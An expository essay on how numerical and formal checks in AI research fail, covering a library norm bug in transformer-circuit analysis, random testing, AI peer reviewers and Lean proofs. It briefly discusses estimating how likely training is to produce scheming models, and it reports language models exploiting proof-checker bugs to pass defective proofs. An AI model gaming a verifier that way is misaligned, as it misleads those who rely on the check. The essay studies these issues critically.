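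The sampling method may also explain it. Suppose the loss is x² and a second parameter, y, has no effect within a bounded region. The area with loss below ε shrinks like √ε. But along any fixed direction that isn't exactly flat, the distance r at which the loss reaches ε also shrinks like √ε, so an area estimate based on r² shrinks like ε. With millions of parameters, random directions are almost never close to a flat one, so the estimate would have a slope of n/2 even if many flat directions existed.

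### Testing the estimators on known answers

Computing λ exactly requires a difficult technique from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), this makes exact computation intractable for most networks, and samplers have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy on them. Bounding λ is also difficult. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends an earlier formula that covered only ordinary points in the set of solutions, because that formula was sometimes far from the known value. Special points matter because λ can be different there. For example, the solutions of the loss (x² − y³)² form a curve where λ is 5/12 at the one sharp point and ½ everywhere else.

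Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, are an exception, because Miki Aoyagi derived their learning coefficients exactly. The smallest one with two layers multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. When the target output is 0, its loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², which has the same form as the x²y² example.

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) used these networks to test an estimator of λ near a particular solution. A random walk around the solution visits points in proportion to exp(−tL), where L is the excess loss at each point. The estimate is t times the average of L over the walk. The estimates matched the known values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, even when the walk started from a point found by ordinary training.

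Furman and Lau (2024) note in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the best solutions, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them. They expect the two values to be close but don't know that they are.

Even a perfect sampler can miss the limit. For x²y², the average of tL is about ½ − 1/(ln t + 1.96), which is 0.41 at t = 10,000 rather than the limiting value of ½. An error of 0.09 is large for a coefficient of ½ but would be too small to notice for one in the thousands, so the two-parameter case can reveal it when tests on large networks can't.

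### From volume to what training finds

Suppose we knew the volumes of two regions A and B exactly. Scherlis and Belrose split the odds that training ends in one or the other into two parts:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = ln(volume of A / volume of B) + ln(density in A / density in B)

The density is how much more often training reaches a region than random sampling would. If training were equally likely to reach any setting with the same loss, the second term would be zero for regions with equal loss. They think this is probably false for real networks, and a two-parameter bowl with curvature 1 in one direction and 10 in the other shows one reason. A Bayesian learner with plenty of data has a spread of settings about a third as wide in the steep direction as in the shallow one. Noiseless gradient descent multiplies the width by e^(−t) in the shallow direction and e^(−10t) in the steep one, so at t = 1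 the spread is about 8,000 times narrower in the steep direction.

They therefore prefer a weaker hypothesis, that training is fair between basins even if not within them. Chiang and colleagues provide some evidence for this on very simple tasks. They drew parameters at random until a network fitted the training data, and these networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent.

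For scheming, even the first term is unknown. The method measures the region around one trained network, but the argument is about all schemers together. A single region with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is smaller than 10³⁰ separate regions with a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰ each, which total 10⁻⁹⁰, and nobody knows how many separate regions of either kind there are.

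## How do the checks themselves go wrong, and how much does a passed check prove?

The code behind a numerical check can be wrong. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) published a diagram in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* showing which parts of a small language model feed into which others, but a bug in their software hid some of the connections. Their later correction describes the bug exactly, so we can work out which tests would have caught it.

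### How strongly one attention head feeds another

The model in the diagram has two layers of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Each position has a vector, with 768 numbers in most of the paper's models. A head works with 64 dimensions at a time and has four matrices:

- V reads 64 directions of the vector at the position the head attends to, and O writes the result into 64 directions of the vector at the current position.
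- Q reads 64 directions at the current position, and K reads 64 at each position the head could attend to. The head attends most strongly where the two results match.

The product OV therefore describes what a head copies, and QᵀK describes what it looks for. Both are 768 × 768 matrices. A second-layer head can look for something that a first-layer head has written. Elhage and colleagues measure how far it does so with the ratio

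‖Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁‖ / (‖Q₂ᵀK₂‖ ‖O₁V₁‖)

The subscripts give the layer, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Similar ratios cover connections through the second head's queries and values. Elhage and colleagues subtract from each ratio the average for random matrices of the same shapes.

For randomly oriented matrices, the mean square of the ratio is 1/768, so its typical value is 0.036, the same as the typical cosine of two random directions. *Formalizing composition* analyses the ratio by comparing the directions that one matrix writes with those that the other reads. When both heads use all 64 of their directions equally, the ratio is 0.125 if the second head reads exactly the directions that the first writes, and 0.016 if they share a single direction and are otherwise perpendicular. The second figure is less than half the random value,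 so a clean connection through one direction would come out negative after the subtraction. Most heads in the model score well below random matrices, but that alone doesn't show that they are unconnected.

The original diagram showed only one important first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. It fed into several second-layer heads that Elhage and colleagues call induction heads. When "Harry" appears again in a text, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Harry" and copies it. It can find that token because the first-layer head has marked each token with its predecessor, so an earlier "Potter" carries the mark "comes after Harry".

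### What the code calculated instead

Other parts of the paper use matrices with a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens, or 2.5 billion entries. To avoid computing these in full, Elhage and colleagues wrote a library that relies on the fact that the matrix products AB and BA have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal) and the same eigenvalues, apart from extra zeros. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other can therefore reduce the problem to a 64 × 64 matrix.

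The library applied the same rule to the Frobenius norm, for which it is false. For example, let A be the column (1, 0) and B the row (0, 1). Then AB and BA both have trace 0, but their norms differ. AB is a 2 × 2 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is 1, while BA is the number 0, so its norm is 0.

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, explains in the correction that the code calculated ‖K₂O₁V₁Q₂ᵀ‖ or ‖V₁Q₂ᵀK₂O₁‖ instead of ‖Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁‖. The mistaken norms are large when the second head's query uses the same kind of information that the first head has moved. Induction heads need this match because they compare the current token with the information the first head moved about previous tokens. The error therefore highlighted induction heads and filtered out other connections, which made the diagram look unusually clear.

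In the corrected diagram, the head that attends to the previous token is as important as before, but there are more connections. Most importantly, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the claim that only one first-layer head mattered was wrong.

The paper's main discovery, induction heads, survived because other evidence for it didn't use the norm. When Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the heads attended to the positions the theory predicts. They also examined eigenvalues, for which the reordering rule is valid. In a separate experiment, removing the connections through values made the model's predictions only slightly worse.

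Comparing the library with ordinary matrix multiplication would have exposed the bug at once. If we fill the four matrices with independent random numbers of variance 1, the expected squared norm of the product is found by multiplying the dimensions along the chain:

- correct order: 768 × 64 × 768 × 64 × 768
- either faulty order: 64 × 768 × 64 × 768 × 64

The first is 12 times the second, so the library's norm would have been too small by a factor of about 3.5 (the square root of 12). Elhage and colleagues could have done without the library, because with 12 heads in each layer and three kinds of connection, the diagram needs 432 products of 768 × 768 matrices, which a laptop can compute in a few seconds.

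Subtracting a random baseline doesn't reveal such a bug if the baseline comes from the same code. Both numbers are wrong in the same way, so unrelated heads still score about zero. Comparing the baseline with the theoretical value of 0.036 would have revealed the bug. The faulty code would have given a baseline of about 0.010 if the bug affected only the numerator, and 0.125 if it affected all three norms.

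TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025) shows code from a public library that handles the same kind of matrix and avoids the mistake. The code computes eigenvalues from the reordered product, but the norm from the singular values of the original product. The page reports that tests run 96% of the file's code. A wrong norm would not lower that figure, because a line counts as covered whenever a test runs it, even if the test never checks the result.

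*Spectral norm value test (#121068)*, a proposed change to the machine-learning library PyTorch, added a test that the library computes the spectral norm (a matrix's largest singular value) correctly. According to the proposal, the code already had extensive tests, but none of them seemed to check that the value was correct.

### Six ways a check can fail

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Sanderson's optimiser barely penalised vectors that pointed the same way, so clumps scored well |
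| Hidden outliers | A million random directions can miss the rare ones that contribute almost all of a region's volume |
| Mismatched definitions | Heimersheim compared scores for "variance explained" that came from different formulas |
| Lost precision | Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻⁹¹ to 1 |
| Unrepresentative toy model | A network with one computing layer can't show how errors grow between layers |
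| True alarm dismissed as noise | Wentworth and Lorell saw counterexamples to their theorem and blamed rounding |

Mismatched definitions do little harm as long as all the numbers come from one source. Heimersheim found that the two formulas for variance explained give roughly proportional results within a layer, so either can be used to compare autoencoders. But the ratio differs between layers, and comparing a score from one formula with a score from the other is of little use.

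Automated interpretability scores have a similar problem, because they depend on which language models write and judge the explanations and on how researchers use those models. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested four such scores with two language models, varying the method in four ways, and found that the scores do not reliably reflect stable properties of the features. This undermines comparisons between papers. Comparisons within one experiment, such as trained versus random autoencoders, are safer because the method stays the same.

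Precautions against numerical errors can also introduce them. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, code for the KL divergence often replaces every probability below some small number, such as 10⁻¹⁰, with that number. If a coin is fair but an observer gives tails probability zero, such code returns about 10.8, but the correct answer is infinity. A search for very large divergences would then miss the infinite ones.

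### How much a pass proves

A passed check is strong evidence only if a false claim would probably have failed it. Suppose we think a claim is as likely to be true as false. If a false claim would pass the check 1% of the time, a pass reduces the probability that the claim is false from 50% to about 1%. If a false claim would nearly always pass, that probability stays at about 50%.

For a claim about an average, we can calculate how large an error must be for a simulation to detect it. The average of n independent draws, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard error of σ/√n. In McGrath's two-input network, storing a blend of the inputs gives a squared error that averages 1/12, or 0.083, with a standard deviation of 0.099. A hundred random inputs give a standard error of 0.01, which is small enough to distinguish 1/12 from 1/3 easily. Distinguishing 0.083 from 0.084 by three standard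 errors would take about 90,000 draws, and each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many.

The standard error can mislead because researchers usually estimate σ from the same draws. If a million random directions all miss the rare ones that contribute almost all of a region's volume, every sampled radius can be the same, making the estimated standard error zero.

If a claim that should hold in every case fails in a fraction p of them, the chance that n random cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Beirami and colleagues tested their conjecture about best-of-n sampling on tens of thousands of random cases. By this rule, 30,000 passes still allow a failure rate of up to about 1 in 10,000, and this limit applies only to the kinds of case that the program generates.

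### Why random tests suit equations better than inequalities

For equations between polynomials, a few random tests are nearly conclusive. If two polynomials in x differ, their difference is a nonzero polynomial of some degree k, so it has at most k roots. If we pick x at random from a set of n numbers, the two polynomials agree by accident with probability at most k/n. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this bound to any number of variables, each picked independently from the same set.

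The library's false rule for the norm is an example. The squared norm of a product of four matrices is a polynomial of degree 8 in their entries, since each matrix appears twice. If we pick every entry at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000, the rule passes one test with probability at most 8/1,000, and two independent tests with probability at most 0.000064. Small matrices are enough, and whole numbers avoid rounding.

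The guarantee depends on picking the matrix entries freely. If A and B are both symmetric, BA is the transpose of AB and has the same norm, so a programmer who tested the rule only on symmetric matrices, such as diagonal ones, would see it pass every time.

Other false equations are just as easy to expose, even if they aren't polynomial. Substituting a single case reveals the error in Luisto's formula for the number of nearly perpendicular directions. The commenter who calculated that two ways of storing features have equal error at p = 0.2 could have caught the mistake by substituting that value into both error formulas, which give 0.13 and 0.08.

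Inequalities are harder to check because they can hold in almost every case and fail only in a small region. The resampling theorem about natural latents is an inequality of this kind. In the lottery counterexample, three yes-or-no variables have eight possible outcomes, and the error grows more than ninefold only if five of the eight probabilities are below about 1 in 17,000. If we choose the probabilities uniformly at random from all sets of eight that add up to 1, this happens about twice in 10¹⁸ draws. A computer that tried a billion draws a second would need about 18 years to produce one such case.

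After a billion passes, the rule of three would correctly bound the failure rate at 3 in a billion. But the theorem is true only if the inequality always holds, so a single failure refutes it.

Choosing random cases differently can help a great deal. Suppose we choose the logarithm of each probability uniformly, with each probability between 10⁻¹² and 1, and then rescale all eight to add up to 1. The same five probabilities are then below 1 in 17,000 in about 3% of draws. Not all of these draws break the theorem, but the program at least tests cases in the region where counterexamples occur.

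Counterexample search uses the result of each case to choose the next. An optimiser can start from an ordinary distribution and keep changing it to increase the error ratio. This can find cases that random sampling would never reach, but a search that finds no counterexample doesn't show how often the claim fails, because its cases are not a random sample. Wentworth and Lorell's optimiser stopped just inside the bound they had proved, but Gillen and Harwood's program found a violation of the same theorem.

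### Testing the checker

We can test a search by running it on a false claim whose counterexamples we already know. For example, we could run it on the claim that the KL divergence is never more than five times the second-order expansion that Wentworth and Lorell used. If the search finds no counterexample to that claim, its failure to find one to an open conjecture is little evidence for that conjecture.

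Simulated data with a known answer can test a measurement in the same way, but one or two cases may not be enough. Suppose each of the four matrices in the attention-head example uses 64 perpendicular directions of length 1. The norm should then have these values:

| Test case | Correct norm | Library's norm |
|---|---|---|
| Second head's keys read nothing that the first head writes | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal induction head: keys read exactly what the first head writes, and queries read the same directions as the first head | 8 | 8 |
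| Same keys, but queries read directions perpendicular to those the first head reads | 8 | 0 |
| All directions random | 2.3 | 0.67 |

A programmer would naturally try the first two cases, one with no connection and one with the connection the paper is about, but the faulty library passes both. The third case exposes the bug by changing the queries, which shouldn't affect the norm here.

Another test is to make a change that shouldn't matter. If we multiply one of a head's 64 query coordinates by 10 and divide the matching key coordinate by 10, the head behaves the same, so Q₂ᵀK₂ and the correct norm don't change. But for random matrices, the norm with the factors in a faulty order, ‖K₂O₁V₁Q₂ᵀ‖, rises by about 60%. Making the same change to V₁ and O₁ exposes the other faulty order. We don't need to know the right answer to run either test.

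Optimisers also depend on gradients, and a wrong gradient can make a search fail where a counterexample exists. We can test a formula for the slope of a function f by comparing it with the finite difference

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

The step h can be too large or too small. The slope of ln x at x = 1 is exactly 1. With ordinary 16-digit arithmetic, a step of 0.1 gives 1.003, and a step of 10⁻⁵ gives a result correct to about ten digits. A step of 10⁻¹⁵ gives about 1.05, because rounding changes 1 + h and 1 − h by a noticeable fraction of h.

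A correct gradient doesn't guarantee a correct function. Sanderson's cost function and the library's norm would both pass this test, since each has a well-defined slope.

Computing the same number by two independent methods can detect errors in the function itself. PyTorch's *test linalg*, a file of tests for linear algebra, compares the library's outer product with that of NumPy, a separate library. Similarly, the squared Frobenius norm can be computed by adding up either the squared entries of the full product or its squared singular values. The two methods have to be different enough not to share a mistake. Running the faulty library twice, or translating its reordering rule into another programming language, would reproduce the wrong answer.

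The second route can also be faulty. In the discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen or Harwood reported that SymPy, the library that had confirmed their counterexample, sometimes lost precision without warning, which had caused substantial errors in a few KL divergences. Repeating a calculation with 50 digits and then with 100 helps to distinguish rounding errors from real violations, provided that the software really uses the extra digits. A violation caused by rounding should shrink or disappear, while a real one should stay the same.

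## Which habits catch errors before a claim spreads?

A few minutes of calculation would have exposed many of the errors described so far, yet several went uncorrected for months or years. The table compares ten cases. Most of the delays are bounds rather than exact figures because some sources give only a year.

| Claim | Error | Who found it, and how | Delay | Cheapest sufficient check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
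| A two-input network has three natural solutions | A missing case | Tom McGrath, by integration | None: the comment appeared with the paper | Work out the error of a blend |
| Only one first-layer head matters to induction heads | A bug in a library | Authors' own notice | Notice undated | Multiply the matrices in the ordinary way |
| 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions are all 89° to 91° apart | Outliers at the edge of the plot | Author's own notice | Under 16 months | Print the largest cosine |
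| A formula gives the exact KL divergence of best-of-n | It ignores repeated answers | Beirami and colleagues, with a two-answer model | Over 3 years | The same |
| Errors stay small when circuits share neurons | A missing step in an induction | Readers, by algebra | At least 7 months until the notice | Simulate two layers |
| Hierarchy appears as right angles | No baseline | Golechha and colleagues, with random token vectors | Under 18 months | Shuffle the words |
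| 50 neurons compute 100 functions | A side effect of the set-up | Bhagat and colleagues, by removing it | Under a year | The same |
| Resampling nearly preserves redundancy | An invalid approximation | Harwood and Gillen, by counterexample search | At most 3 months | Recompute the suspicious cases exactly |
| Clustering explains up to 90% of the variance | Two definitions of one score | Another researcher, by trying to reproduce it | Undated | Use one formula for both methods |
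| Similarity scores show that large models converge | No baseline | Gröger and colleagues, by shuffling | Over a year | The same |

The limit for the 10,000 vectors runs from 31 August 2024, the lesson's date, to the end of 2025, the year Luisto described the fault. The limit for the right angles runs from the start of 2024 to June 2025, when *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) cited the critique. The delay for resampling starts in August 2025, when the larger proof that relied on the theorem appeared.

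Outsiders found at least eight of the ten errors. McGrath's correction is the only one that reached readers with the claim, because *Toy Models of Superposition* had invited comments before publication. Wentworth and Lorell's bounty had a similar effect by accident, since it had already drawn Harwood and Gillen to the problem.

The table leaves out the argument about counting schemers because its defenders and critics still disagree about what the mistake was. It also leaves out any errors that haven't been caught or made public. Nobody counted the checks that passed, so we can't tell from these cases how often a check finds an error.

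The delays are also biased downwards, because an error published in 2024 can't yet have a delay of more than three years. A 1985 paper by the economist Jean Tirole contained an error, and the correction appeared only in May 2026. *Position* could not have listed this example. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) uses Tirole's paper as a test case for AI models.

### Error rates in published papers

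Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured error rates by running a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. They chose the papers at random, so the sample did not depend on complaints. The checker first listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculations, and a second pass removed suspected false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in the mathematics.

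The researchers examined 316 of the checker's flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them overall and 67% of the mathematical ones. If the 83% and 60% rates hold for ordinary papers, the true average is 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper.

That figure is rough, because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of issues in mathematics papers, warns that planting can produce obscure errors that would not arise in practice. Its examples of natural errors include applying a lemma where its hypotheses don't hold, which is close to what went wrong with the resampling theorem.

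Most of the mistakes in Bianchi and colleagues' sample are minor, but 24–36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that the checker rated as potentially substantive. In one example, the checker objected to a step in a 2021 conference paper's proof that certain graph neural networks give different outputs for different graphs. In Bianchi and colleagues' paraphrase, the network computes each node's value from the node's own features and its parents' values, then pools the values of all nodes without children.

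Trying two very small graphs shows that the theorem itself, as paraphrased, is false. Let c and d be the childless nodes. In the first graph, both have the same parent, a. In the second, c's parent is a and d's parent is b, which has the same features as a. The values of c and d are the same in both graphs, so the outputs are the same too, although the first graph has three nodes and the second has four.

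The number of flagged mistakes per paper at NeurIPS, one of the venues, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't fully explain the increase. The sample doesn't include forum posts, where much of the work on alignment theory appears.

### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that machine-learning conferences have no good way to correct such errors after publication. Unlike journals, the conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way to attach an erratum. One conference, ICLR, allows public comments, but few people see them. Reviewers have only a few weeks for each round, and finding and demonstrating a deep flaw often takes longer.

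They propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track, in which referees would review criticisms of earlier papers and the criticised researchers could take part. As one reason, they cite a researcher who discovered that a new training method had beaten a badly tuned competitor but reported this only on Twitter, believing the field would not value a paper about it. Their list of contested results includes the best-of-n formula, and they knew of nobody who had re-examined the studies that used it.

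As further evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues note that a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) has only 2% as many citations as the original. This is weak evidence, since a critique can be effective even if few papers cite it. A better measure would be the share of later papers citing the original that also mention the critique. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience because little peer-reviewed evidence exists on what happens to critiques.

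A track would probably help most with errors like the one in the best-of-n formula, which spread through formal papers for more than three years. It would help less with errors in forum posts, which already have comment sections. The resampling error came to light on a forum within three months, faster than most conferences could have reviewed a submission about it. But two cases are too few to show that forums are generally faster, especially since Harwood and Gillen already had a reason to read that proof closely.

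### AI models as checkers

A review by an AI model now costs less than most of the calculations in the table. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems or settings. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors at about 30 cents per paper, and the worst found 30 errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used the same method on 74 papers from eight fields, including mathematics and machine learning. Litvak reports that its best set-up found 71.6% of the planted errors.

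Together, the eleven systems found 93 of Litvak's errors. If they had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed only about one error in 6,500, so they clearly tend to miss the same errors. Running the same model three times revealed no new errors, but adding a different model usually revealed some. It therefore makes sense to spend money on a second model before a second run.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, meaning Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, for example, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. This is worrying for interpretability, since a missing baseline is also an omission. A researcher can compensate by asking the system what a random model would score, instead of asking it to find errors in the text.

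Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so an author would have to read about 51 comments per paper to find seven planted errors. Some of the other comments may be correct too, because the original papers had flaws of their own.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms on 30 papers without planted errors, 15 from astrophysics and 15 from machine learning. A panel judged 3% of general comments from the leading systems to be clearly false. For comments about mathematics, the share was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

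The share of false flags depends on how many errors there are to find, so the 67% can be consistent with the 17% in Bianchi and colleagues' test. Suppose a checker finds 60% of real errors and raises one false alarm per paper. With five errors per paper, it raises three correct flags for every false one, so 25% of its flags are false. With one error per two papers, it raises 0.3 correct flags for every false one, so 77% are false. Bianchi and colleagues checked flags only in papers where the checker had already reported something potentially substantive, which favours a low share of false ones.

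False alarms about mathematics take less time to dismiss than most. If a model flags a constant in a formula as wrong, substituting numbers will often show within minutes whether it is. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of doing economic theory with AI agents, treats every objection from the AI verifier as a lead for a human to examine. It warns that the verifier and the model proposing the proof can make the same mistake. Its simulations used a single seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, although repeating a simulation with several seeds usually takes little effort. One simulation also had a precision problem that the write-up barely discussed.

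A counterexample is more useful than a comment because anyone can check it. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* tested AI models on four papers with known errors. For Tirole's paper, ChatGPT Pro constructed a counterexample with its memory and web search switched off. This counterexample differed from the published one, so the model had probably not copied it. The other models did worse across the four papers.

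Repeated reviews that find nothing are much weaker evidence. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and another AI model reviewed. OSVerify, a system for checking mathematics, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision.

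### What a formal proof settles

A proof assistant such as Lean is more thorough than any reviewer because it checks every step. It would have rejected the faulty expansion in the resampling proof. But Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, which may differ from what the author meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a flawed formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version, and a failed attempt would at least alert the author. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous because its proof will pass. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how an AI system solved a formal version of a Paul Erdős problem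 that was easier than the one he meant. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

Such mismatches are common even in careful work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them. They also found that seven of the original papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial ones, without which their theorems were false. Formal Conjectures, a collection of about 3,600 statements, had needed 511 corrections by October 2026.

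Numerical checks can find many of these mismatches. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists several traps in Lean's conventions. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The KL divergence has a similar trap, because Lean's standard library defines both division by zero and the logarithm of zero as 0. Suppose a researcher copies the textbook formula into Lean with ordinary real numbers and tests it on a fair coin and an observer who gives tails probability 0. The divergence should be infinite, but the tails term becomes 0 and the heads term is ½ ln ½, for a total of −0.35. A KL divergence can't be negative, so this one case shows that the definition is wrong before anyone tries to prove theorems about it.

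OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how much checking can remain after proofs are done. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add that 14 others needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at this level.

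About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is not evidence that the code made a difference, because all three were withdrawn for the same error and so count as one event, and a randomly chosen manuscript had a 55% chance of having no code anyway. A better reason to trust the proofs that Lean accepted is that a sign error that breaks an argument would stop the proof from passing.

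Readers still need to compare the formal statement with the paper. Xena found that in about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that some of the translations were unfinished.

*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that mathematicians who report a proof found by a language model should also give readers a formal version, because such proofs are often wrong in subtle ways. It accepts that a formal proof isn't certain to be correct, because language models have found bugs in proof checkers and used them to pass defective proofs. But a formal proof is still much more likely to be correct than a long, unfamiliar informal one, and easier to check.

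Formalising a proof in Lean quickly became much easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recommends having AI models write the Lean code while the mathematician checks the definitions and statements. Taylor, who has little programming experience, could do this with confidence after about ten hours of classes. Taylor and a colleague started in February 2026 and had two of their papers in Lean within a month. *Paper2Lean* (2026) translated 20 papers on optimisation, a field close to machine learning. The corrected code came to 110,910 lines, about 5,500 per paper, and experts had to make some of the corrections by hand.

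Taylor also uses Lean for checkpoints. A paper of more than a hundred pages on differential equations often consists of five or six parts that have to fit together at the end. Verifying each part as it is finished lets a researcher take more risks with the next one. The same approach would suit the theory of natural latents, where much was meant to build on a single result. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that helps researchers in statistics and machine learning find gaps in their own papers. It prompts the author to clarify any statement that has more than one reading.

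A proof assistant can't establish that a theorem's assumptions hold for a real network. For example, Lorell's Lean proof about natural latents doesn't show that any model's concepts are even approximately natural latents. A Lean proof of Kwa and colleagues' theorem about KL penalties would confirm what follows if a reward model's errors are independent of true quality, but only measurements on reward models can show whether they are.

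The same is true of software. The library with the faulty norm was ordinary code, so its bug could have remained even if every theorem in the paper had been formally proved.

### How corrections travel

OpenAI was able to withdraw three manuscripts within a day partly because it had published them in a repository with a protocol for revisions, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many claims are published in forms that are harder to change. In the written lesson, Sanderson and Sun explain the error about the 10,000 vectors, but the video still shows the faulty demonstration. The lesson shows only its original date, so readers can't tell when the correction was added.

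Elhage and colleagues kept their faulty diagram of attention heads and added a notice about the bug. Anyone who had relied on the diagram can see what changed, which a silent replacement would have hidden. Heimersheim similarly corrected the post on clustering and moved the old figures to a comment. But a notice only helps readers who return to the page, and most people who read a blog post or watch a video have no reason to.

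Retractions can come after a claim has spread widely. A 2025 study reporting large gains in student learning from ChatGPT had been cited hundreds of times when its publisher retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. AI models can spread retracted claims further. In a test described in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers. It cited retracted papers in five cases but advised caution in only three. The test used GPT-4o, now an old model.

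Hedging a claim doesn't stop it from spreading either. In an early post on sparse autoencoders, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, described "very weak, tentative evidence" that a language model with 256 dimensions had more than 100,000 features in superposition, or about 390 per dimension. They said they weren't at all confident in the number, but added that if it was right, extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them.

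Sharkey later regretted giving a specific figure, because many people seemed to read too much into it despite the qualifications. The results on language models had been underwhelming, and Sharkey strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained long enough. Sharkey thought it might have been better to leave those results out, or at least to give no number.

Running the same method on artificial data with a known number of features, using as little training as the language model runs had, would have shown whether it returned the right number. Comparing the number with a known bound would not have helped. In 256 dimensions, greedy selection guarantees 100,000 directions if cosines of up to 0.31 are acceptable, the cosine between neighbouring spokes of the pentagon. This shows that the figure was possible, which is very weak evidence that it was right.

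Other mistakes in the post were easier to catch. The team had divided the penalty on the coefficients by the number of directions in the autoencoder, so doubling that number halved the penalty for the same coefficients. This made good settings harder to find. Another researcher, Logan Smith, pointed out the mistake.

A reader of Sharkey's later comments also checked the penalty on the smallest possible case, an autoencoder with one direction that has to reproduce the number 2. For a positive answer x, the loss is the squared error plus the size of the answer, or (x − 2)² + x, which is smallest at x = 1.5. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder answer too low even when it has nothing else to learn. The reader had previously thought this kind of penalty was exactly right for the purpose.

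Sharkey still defends publishing quick, rough results, which was Conjecture's policy at the time. Two other teams used the method, or a slight modification of it, in parallel in 2023, and Sharkey estimates that the post brought this research forward by 0.1 to 4 months.
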